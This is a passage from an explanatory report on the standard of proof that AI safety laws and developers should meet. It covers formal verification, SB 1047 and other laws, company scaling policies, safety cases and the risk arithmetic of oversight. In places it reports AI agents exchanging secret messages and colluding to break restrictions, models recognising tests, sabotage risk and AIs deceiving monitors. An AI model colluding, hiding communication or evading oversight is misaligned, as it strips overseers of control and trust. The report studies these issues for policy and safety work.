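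For the pump, the world model might include a motor that delivers up to 5% more than the controller requests. The engineers would then lower the controller's limit to 9.5 milligrams, because 9.5 × 1.05 is 9.975. They only need to know the range of the error. The same method could work for people, by allowing for anything they might plausibly do instead of predicting what they will do. But if the model includes a nurse who might give any injection at all, no proof can rule out an overdose.

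The world model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the probability of it being wrong at each step is at most ε, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If each step lasts a second and ε is one in a million, this lower bound is about 92% over a day but only about 7% over a month. The pump may do much better than that, but the proof does not establish that it will.

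### What counts as harm?

Writing a specification for a chatbot is much harder than writing one for a pump. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a developer would need a world model that covers a large part of human life, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. People also disagree about what harm is.

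Developers could use something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints. But a chatbot trained to minimise complaints might learn to flatter its users. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

Yao's argument about defining safety is better than the theorems. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for a complicated task. If they can't write down the rules for being helpful, they probably can't write down a complete definition of safety either. This is a strong objection to any proof that an AI will do no serious harm, but a much weaker one to proofs of narrow properties. It is easy to specify that nobody can log in without a valid password, or that a DNA synthesiser can't make any virus on a list.

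But a list of known viruses offers no protection against a new one. Proving that a machine can't make anything dangerous would require a model of what any DNA sequence could do to a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single stripped-down bacterium, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such a proposal would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He likes verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

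Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI could carry out a complicated plan against humanity only if it could predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. But the AI would need to predict only what matters to its plan, whereas a safety model has to cover everything the AI might do. The dangerous AI might also be built before the safety model.

Recent research supports some of this caution. Yu's literature review, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), concludes that accurate predictions aren't enough to make a world model safe, because errors in sensing, memory or planning can still lead to dangerous decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents build models that software can verify as the agents learn, but this is mostly a plan for future research.

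Dalrymple and colleagues also say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps regulators, who can dispute a written assumption about a pump's motor more easily than a developer's general confidence in an AI model.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI would soon be good enough at finding proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it the next day.

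No human yet fully understands the proof, as the mathematician James Maynard noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But people can know it is correct without understanding it or trusting Claude, because several independent programs checked it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, which largely answers the worry that the checkers themselves could be wrong. An enormous proof about an AI system could be trustworthy in the same way.

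But a computer can check a proof of the wrong theorem just as easily, so the Lean experts also had to confirm that Alpöge had proved the right one. They compared his theorem with a statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had described that statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), before anyone had a proof.

The hypothesis is short, mathematicians agree on what it means, and it makes no claim about the physical world. None of this is true of the claim "this AI will do no serious harm". An AI that could prove any provable theorem would still prove that T never exceeds 10 for the faulty pump. It could look for cases the specification missed, such as the negative dose, but people would have to decide whether the corrected specification covered everything they cared about. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the work of proving,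 trust will concentrate "into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

### What governments are paying for

Ammann's programme belongs to ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. When the programme began in 2024, under David Dalrymple, its aims included building a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. ARIA also planned to pay a team to develop the AI this would need. According to ARIA (2025), it cancelled that plan because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same abilities. It moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools for writing and checking proofs.

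By May 2026, Ammann thought that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, due to end in 2027, now focuses on cybersecurity and may later move on to power grids and medical devices. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists £22 million in funding for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

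This work could help AI developers even though it cannot show whether a frontier model is safe in general. If a developer proved that the software guarding a model's weights had no flaw that a thief could use, theft would be less likely, although a thief could still bribe an employee. Under the threshold reading, the proof would lower one part of the total risk. As such proofs become easier to produce, they may also become a reasonable precaution required under the duty-of-care reading.

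## What standard have AI laws and companies set?

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to write rules for frontier models although no test or proof can yet show that such a model is safe. Some early drafts would have required developers to rule out disaster. Most of the rules now in force require much less, and the strictest proposals of 2026 are bans, which set no standard of proof.

### California

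In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill about models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any developer was then known to have used. Under the bill, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" before training such a model if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone make a weapon that could kill many people, and carrying out cyberattacks that did $500 million of damage. The developer also had to leave a margin for safety, allow for changes others might later make to the model, and certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

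Critics said nobody could do this. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research company Answer.AI, argued that a model is a general-purpose tool, so its maker can't know what people will adapt it to do. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, compared the bill to making electric motor manufacturers liable for every harmful machine that contains their motors. He said motor companies would then close or make motors too small to be useful.

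The objection is not decisive, because the bill made the determination an exemption, not a requirement for training. A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train its model if it took precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft and keeping the ability to shut the model down. It could also release the model afterwards unless an unreasonable risk remained. So even the first draft fitted the threshold reading, although its key phrase sounded like the strict one.

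Wiener softened the wording twice.

| Version of SB 1047 | What the developer had to do | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or else take special precautions | Threshold |
| Early summer 2024 | Give "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Threshold |
| August 2024 | Take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm | Mostly duty of care |

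One of the amended versions specified that "reasonable assurance" did not mean full certainty or even practical certainty. That should have answered the objection that the standard was impossible to meet, but developers still didn't know how much assurance a court would require. "Reasonable care" was more familiar because American courts have used it in negligence cases for well over a century.

"Reasonable care" and "reasonable assurance" can lead to different results. Suppose a developer has taken every precaution known to the industry and still thinks there is a 2% chance that its model could help terrorists make a weapon. It has probably taken reasonable care, because a sensible competitor would have done nothing more. But it may not be able to give reasonable assurance, because a 2% chance of a massacre is high, even after every known precaution. The change from assurance to care therefore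 helped developers most where nobody knows how to make a model safe. The final bill did keep one limit on the risk itself, a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Anthropic had asked for many of the August changes, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, even if nobody used them for anything risky, and that it could give the public a "false sense of security". Neither objection concerns whether developers could have met the standard, so his veto is weak evidence on that question.

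Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a developer's AI will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each.

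The state doesn't set a maximum level of risk. Each developer sets its own thresholds, and a company with lax ones could comply by publishing and following them. SB 53 requires less than even the duty-of-care reading, since the published precautions don't have to be reasonable. But companies must now make their precautions public and are legally required to follow them.

### New York and the European Union

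New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this prohibition and made the act similar to California's SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

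The European Union's AI Act stays closer to the idea that AI must meet a safety threshold. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reduce the risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The EU planned to apply these duties from August 2026 but has postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk systems.

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations could pose "systemic" risks and requires its developer to assess and mitigate them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

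A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it must decide in advance which levels of risk it will accept, describe them in measurable terms and leave a safety margin. The developer may keep developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign.

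The code is the closest thing in force to the rule in FLI's letter. It applies during development, and a developer must stop if it can't conclude that the risks are acceptable. But the developer sets its own standard for acceptable risk and judges whether its model meets it. The Commission can challenge that judgement, though it has no official numerical threshold to compare it with.

A US federal law might eventually define "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A draft that circulated in Congress in June 2026 would do so, and it also covers independent verification organisations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office. If those organisations did the judging, developers would lose the power to judge their own compliance, which the European code gives them.

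### The bills to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on less powerful systems, and sets very different conditions for each.

The pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to the bill's official summary, as reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). By most estimates GPT-4 was already above that level, so the threshold is about as low as the one in FLI's letter. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and its approval before deploying a system.

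The pause could end without anyone showing that AI was safe. It would last until the government completed two tasks, much as biologists had to wait for a policy during the first halt on gain-of-function research. This condition is achievable, but a government could prolong the pause indefinitely by not hiring anyone. The department's rules would determine whether developers later faced the threshold reading or a duty of care.

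No evidence would lift the ban. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that reversing it would take another act of Congress. The bill also outlaws developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, according to a clause quoted in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and one is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

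The sponsors mainly argue that the companies have admitted they can't control what they are building. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got online in July, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Casar complains that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The sponsors also point out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all promised to stop in some circumstances, and present the bill as a way to enforce those promises.

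The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of several AI developers endorsed the bill. One, an OpenAI safety researcher, said that superintelligence might go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". This argument concerns possible outcomes rather than probabilities, so it fits Gardiner's version of maximin better than it fits a sliding scale. On a press call covered in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Sanders said he would "rather be called an alarmist" than be asleep at the wheel.

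Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has called for an AI agency since 2023, opposed the proposal the day its sponsors announced it, three weeks before they introduced the text. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary but thinks a permanent, unilateral ban is too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also calls the proposal naive about how hard AI abilities are to measure.

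The sponsors addressed a little of this in the final bill. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which some existing models arguably do. A later press release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, changed this to AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity. The bill also directs the government to seek international agreements, but the American ban wouldn't depend on them.

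Marcus instead recommends a rule from Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders. Developers could build more powerful systems once they "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that alignment, control and oversight are sufficient. This is the threshold reading, with an outside judge and the burden of proof on the developer. Marcus likes the rule because it gives companies a reason to work out how to meet it. Under the ban, a company that solved the safety problem would still need to persuade Congress to change the law. Supporters of the ban can reply that this is how democracies make big decisions, and the 2025 Statement also called for public consent. But Congress can take years to pass a law even when the evidence is good.

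Reason's objection concerns the precursor traits. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research, and both abilities are on the list. If that description is right, the ban would outlaw models that companies already use. This is a serious drafting problem, because "could lead to" sets no minimum probability. The ban therefore has the same weakness as the strict reading, since almost any useful ability might somehow lead to superintelligence.

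The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected instead that people would lose benefits, including medical breakthroughs, scientific research, productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Those benefits are good reasons to keep any pause short, but they are a weaker argument against banning only superintelligence, because ITIF doesn't show that they depend on superintelligence or weigh them against the chance of a disaster.

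The bill was still in committee in early November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It expires when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. President Trump, who would have to sign either bill, told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

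In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written by the campaign group ControlAI, on 8 September. ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Legislators don't need a benchmark of human intelligence to apply that definition, but somebody would have to assess, without a real-world trial, whether a system could defeat the army.

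The draft contains no procedure for lifting the ban. Intending to produce "benefits of any kind" is no defence, so the first half of FLI's 2023 sentence, about positive effects, would be irrelevant in court. Following a voluntary safety code is also no defence to intentional development. Where prosecutors allege recklessness, the court would consider a developer's precautions to prevent superintelligence, but not precautions to manage it afterwards. Even a perfect safety case for a superintelligence would therefore not help its developer, who could be sentenced to life in prison.

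For weaker systems, the draft puts the burden of proof on the government. The home secretary would have to prescribe precautions that stop AI from getting materially better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, and would first have to give Parliament a "precautionary assessment", with evidence that the precautions provide a "reasonable degree of assurance" and don't restrict more than the risks require. The assessment would need a review at least every six months. This resembles the European Commission's approach to precaution. Emergency orders to stop an activity would last six months at most, and the home secretary could renew them only while the danger continued.

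Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would not reduce the threat of extinction, and that other AI development could continue under a ban. Under the draft, it is doubtful that frontier developers could continue their other work. Models often become better at hacking as they become better at programming, and the draft treats a material improvement in hacking as creating a presumption of substantial risk. A developer would be guilty of recklessness only if it had also acted unreasonably, but few companies would want to test this in court.

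Sobel's bill has little chance of becoming law. Private member's bills like his very rarely do, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government won't support the bill but is considering narrower measures on national security. Sobel seems to expect this and presents the bill as a way to force the government to deal with the threat. He wants AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

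### What the companies promised

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models by danger into levels based on laboratory biosafety levels, with stronger safeguards required at each level. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if scaling outpaced those safeguards. In the next major version, in October 2024, it promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk below "acceptable levels". This clearly set a threshold for risk, but Anthropic did not give a number for it.

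In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop development on its own. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Time magazine reported that the new policy committed Anthropic to delay only if its leaders thought both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public risk reports.

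The argument is reasonable, since the world might not be safer if only one company stopped. But every competitor can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody stops. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has included a similar exception, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A duty of care that depends on what competitors do can weaken as industry practice weakens, which is a good reason to set the threshold in law.

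The promises have still affected what companies do. In May 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by asking people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants who used the model scored 63% on average, while those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic hadn't established that the model was over the company's danger threshold, but unlike with earlier models, it couldn't rule this out. It therefore released the model with filters to block questions about such weapons and better protection for the model's weights. Two months later, OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT Agent, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe biological harm.

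Both companies responded to scientific uncertainty by adding safeguards rather than withholding the model. This is closer to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration than to FLI's rule.

Amodei went further on 30 November 2026, when he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay the main stage of training its next model until January to improve security and alignment. The company continued smaller-scale research. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities.

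Amodei said no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic didn't say that a model had crossed a threshold. The training delay has a minimum length but no safety test at the end, so it fits the duty-of-care reading. The pause on releases lasts until the filters are good enough, but Anthropic decides when they are. The pause is partial evidence against Sanders's complaint that the companies had done nothing meaningful to back up their words. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

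### Safety cases

A company or regulator that wants more than a list of precautions can ask for a safety case, an argument that a model is safe. In a 2024 paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted these arguments into four types. A developer can argue that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it even if it tried, that it wouldn't try, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe.

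The argument from inability is the easiest to make. For cyberattacks, a developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, breaks each into the skills it needs, and builds tests that are easier than real attacks. If skilled testers can't get the model to pass even these tests, it probably can't help with a real attack. The conclusion depends on the list being complete and on the testers trying as hard as an attacker would.

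This argument no longer works once the model starts passing the tests, as Anthropic found with Opus 4. The developer then has to rely on controls or on the model's motives. Controls are harder to assess because the evidence has to cover people or models actively trying to get around them. Motives are even harder to assess because a model that behaves well in tests may have recognised that it was being tested.

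Geoffrey Irving, of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, acknowledged in 2024 that researchers did not yet know how to write full safety cases for far more capable models. The institute has worked on partial ones, which at least show where evidence is missing. In 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its existing models would sabotage people's work and so contribute to a catastrophe. The company judged this risk to be very low but "not completely negligible". A regulator could compare that conclusion with a risk threshold only if someone could put a number on "very low", which might mean one in a thousand or one in a billion.

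### Putting a number on it

Stuart Russell, who helped FLI with its 2023 letter, has suggested that people might accept a one in 100 million chance per year that AI causes human extinction. He reasons that society already wants nuclear meltdowns to be very rare, and that the limit for extinction should be far lower because extinction would be so much worse.

The number is a judgement. Under the formula for a sliding scale, a one in 100 million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. Many ordinary technologies cause more deaths than that, which may make the limit look too strict, but the calculation leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later. Including them would make the limit look too generous.

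Even a limit much looser than Russell's would rule out the risks some company leaders describe. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. He didn't say this meant extinction, but if it did, and the risk were spread evenly over ten years, the annual risk would be about 2.8%, nearly three million times Russell's limit.

Nobody could verify Russell's figure directly, so a developer would have to calculate it from probabilities that testers can measure. Suppose a system has a 1% chance per year of attempting something catastrophic, monitors miss one such attempt in 1,000, and staff fail to stop one missed attempt in 1,000 before it does lasting damage. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of one in 100 million. But a system clever enough to deceive the monitors might deceive the staff in the same way, in which case the risk would be closer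 to one in 100,000.

Max Tegmark's "Compton constant" is the probability that a race to build highly capable AI ends with humans losing control. People can compare an estimate of this probability with a limit. Tegmark named it after the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, he would have called off the test if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Tegmark wants AI companies to do a similar calculation before they build superintelligence.

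Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark attempted part of it in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They studied a plan in which a weaker AI that people trust supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. They treated supervision as a contest and gave both sides Elo ratings, like chess players. If the supervised AI's rating is D points higher than the supervisor's, the supervisor wins with probability

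1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

With a gap of 400 points, the supervisor would win only about 9% of the time. But supervising may be easier than deceiving. If that advantage is worth 400 points, the supervisor wins half the time in one step. If an intermediate AI splits the gap into two steps of 200 points, the supervisor wins each step 76% of the time and both about 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the total falls to 52%, because each extra step is another chance to fail. Even with the best number of steps, the plan may often fail.

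The researchers estimated the real advantages by having language models play four games, including one in which the supervisor looks for a hidden flaw in code. With a 400-point gap in general ability, the best plan succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% in the other three. Tegmark's estimate of the Compton constant, above 90%, is close to the failure rates in those three games.

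That estimate is far less reliable than Compton's, because physicists knew the laws that govern nuclear reactions. A superintelligence might not behave like a language model playing a game, and its developers could combine supervision with other safeguards. Researchers could test the method by predicting how well today's models will supervise next year's and comparing the predictions with the results. Several correct predictions would be reason to trust the curves more for the next model, but a superintelligence might still be far outside the range of the data.

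## What does waiting cost, and when is it worth the price?

Making developers wait for evidence prevents some disasters, but it also delays products that would have done no harm. The threshold reading depends on how much harm waiting prevents and how much it causes, because a threshold can be so strict that more people die from the delay than are saved, or so lax that it does little good. Researchers have tried to measure both harms for drugs, reactors and chemicals, and economists have modeled the same choice for AI.

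### The cost of too much caution

After Congress began requiring drug companies in 1962 to prove that their products work, new drugs often reached Americans later than Europeans, a delay critics called the "drug lag". In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to calculate what the law had cost.

Using figures from before 1962, Peltzman estimated that companies would have introduced 41 new drugs a year without the law. The actual average was 16, according to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a web page by critics of the FDA. He also found little evidence that useless drugs had become a smaller share of new drugs. If he was right, the law blocked good and bad drugs in about the same proportion.

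Peltzman valued the missing drugs by estimating how much more patients would have been willing to pay for them than the drugs would have cost, and supplemented this with experts' ratings. He concluded that patients had lost far more from missing these drugs than they had saved by not buying useless ones. The net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of Peltzman, puts the harm from preventable sickness and death at $300 million to $400 million a year.

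Milton Friedman publicised the results in Newsweek, but policy experts received studies of this kind very coldly, according to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website. They had some reason to be sceptical. After thalidomide, companies would probably have become more careful even without a new law. Drug research also became less productive in Britain during the 1960s, though less sharply, so the American law can't explain the whole decline in the United States. And what people will pay for a drug is a poor guide to its value if they can't tell whether it works, which is the problem Congress passed the law to address. Peltzman's study is good evidence that requiring proof of benefit does some harm, but weak evidence of how much.

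The harm from waiting is easier to see in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The companies had still tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of people, so this supports gathering evidence quickly more than it supports doing without it.

The FDA normally accepts a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass a trial, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that chance should be for different diseases, using a method described in an earlier version of the paper (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015). Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, which they counted as a harm of 0.07 per patient on a scale where death is 1. Rejecting a drug that works leaves patients without an effective treatment, and they set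 that harm per patient equal to the severity of the disease, calculated from deaths and disability. They then looked for the trial size and pass mark that minimised the total expected harm.

| Disease | Severity (death = 1) | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
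| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The FDA's usual limit is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer, which most patients survive for years. The 2019 version gives a similar range for pancreatic cancer, 23.9% to 27.8%.

These results depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that half of the drugs companies test work. If only one in ten did, a limit of 27.9% would let through about 250 useless drugs for every 100 good ones.

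The other assumption is that a good drug would cure the disease, so the harm of rejecting it equals the disease's entire burden. Few cancer drugs come close to a cure. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Should we accept higher p values than 0.05 for new cancer drugs?*, cite a review of 71 approvals for solid tumours in which the median gain in survival was 2.1 months. If a new drug removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the best limit would be around 4% or 5%, judging by the model's result for a disease of about that severity and rarity.

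Kemp and Prasad add that the official 2.5% understates the uncertainty, because the FDA approves a third of cancer drugs without a comparison group and two thirds on substitute measures such as tumour shrinkage. (Prasad later joined the FDA and helped make one trial its default.) Despite their criticism, a single standard of proof for every product is still hard to defend, but a regulator who relaxes the standard for desperate patients needs a realistic estimate of how much those patients could benefit.

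### Japan without reactors

By May 2012, 14 months after the Fukushima accident, Japan had shut down all its nuclear reactors. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated how many people died because electricity became more expensive.

After the Fukushima disaster, Japan replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels. This raised household electricity prices by 38% in the Tokyo region but only 15% in Chugoku, which had barely used nuclear power. The researchers used these regional differences to separate the effect of prices from other changes after the disaster. In monthly data from 21 cities, a 10% rise in price cut household electricity use by about 3%. Most Japanese homes rely on electricity for heating, and freezing weather killed more people when electricity cost more.

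Neidell and colleagues attribute 1,280 deaths in those cities to the higher prices between 2011 and 2014. If the rest of the country responded similarly, the national total would be over 4,500. They cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from the accident's radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. The national total is unreliable because it assumes similar weather everywhere. Sapporo, in the far north, had about 2,000 hours below freezing a year, while the cities of the Tokyo region averaged 43 hours.

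Shutting down the reactors could only prevent future accidents, so it is more useful to compare the shutdown's death toll with that of a possible next accident than with Fukushima's. Japan's 54 reactors would have run for at most 216 reactor-years over four years. At the world's historical rate of roughly three core damage accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of another accident was about 3%. For the shutdown to prevent as many deaths on average as it caused, such an accident would have had to kill about 140,000 people. If earthquakes made accidents ten times as likely in Japanese reactors as in the average reactor, one would still have had to kill about 14,000.

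This calculation leaves out a harm of the shutdown, deaths from burning more fossil fuel, and a benefit, the reduced risk of losing homes and land in another accident. Keeping the reactors off for a few months to inspect them would have been much easier to justify than keeping them all off for years.

In a speech on biotechnology, *Keynote Address* (Williams, 1989), the American judge Stephen Williams proposed a remedy for such oversights. Health regulators would have to publish a "health opportunity cost impact statement" estimating how much each restriction would harm health, and couldn't ban anything if the ban would do more harm than good. An AI regulator could do the same for a moratorium, but it would have to guess which medical discoveries the moratorium was delaying.

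### The cost of too little caution

Ignoring warnings has probably killed far more people than excessive caution has. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't complete its ban until 1999. Asbestos is one of the cases in a 2001 report on ignored warnings. The second report, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), concludes that late action on known hazards has killed millions of people worldwide. Only five of the 34 case studies describe precautionary action.

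The agency chose most of these cases because they had ended badly, so they can't show how often early warnings are right. Many also involve hazards that people understood for decades before governments acted. A duty of care would have prevented much of the harm from asbestos, even without a requirement to prove it safe before the first sale.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 report, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases in which regulators had acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. They collected 88 alleged examples, mostly from books by critics of regulation, and compared each with reviews by scientific bodies.

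| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 |
| The issue was a trade-off between two risks | 6 |
| It was a false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms concerned swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They are right that critics often cite poor examples of them, including acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer.

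But the 88 cases are a collection of accusations rather than a sample of regulations, so four in 88 isn't the rate at which regulators make mistakes. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some of the cases differently. They counted a case as a false alarm only if there was at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected danger didn't exist. Critics of the strict reading often point out that evidence of harmlessness is hard to get. Here that difficulty works against the critics, because a harmless case without enough evidence isn't counted as a false alarm. If all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 36.

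Overcaution also leaves less evidence than undercaution. Doctors can identify many of the people asbestos killed, but not the patients an unavailable drug would have saved. And when a regulator bans a safe product, people stop using it, so nobody finds out that it was safe.

### Buying time to learn

Waiting is most useful when people expect to learn something and can't reverse a mistake. A government that leaves a forest standing can still cut it down next year, but it can't restore the forest if it cuts first and then learns that a rare species lived there. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value".

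Suppose that a new AI system would produce benefits worth 100 units a year, but has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If its developers wait five years, researchers can devise a test that catches four out of five dangerous systems. The developers will then cancel the project if it fails the test, which cuts the chance of a catastrophe to 1%. Waiting costs 5 × 100 = 500 units and reduces the expected loss by 4% of the size of the catastrophe, L. It pays if

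0.04 × L > 500, or equivalently L > 12,500.

A catastrophe as bad as losing 125 years of benefits is therefore enough to justify a five-year wait. If the five years produce no test and the chance of catastrophe stays at 5%, waiting is not justified however bad the catastrophe would be, because it gives up 500 units of benefits without reducing the risk. A moratorium that also stopped safety research could have this result.

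How long to wait depends on how fast research reduces the risk. Suppose two years of research would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 2%. If waiting those two years forgoes 200 units of benefit, it is worthwhile when L, the loss from a catastrophe, is above about 6,700 units. Waiting another three years forgoes 300 more units but lowers the chance by only one more percentage point, so it is worthwhile only if L is above 30,000. A moratorium with a fixed term can't adjust to how fast the risk falls.

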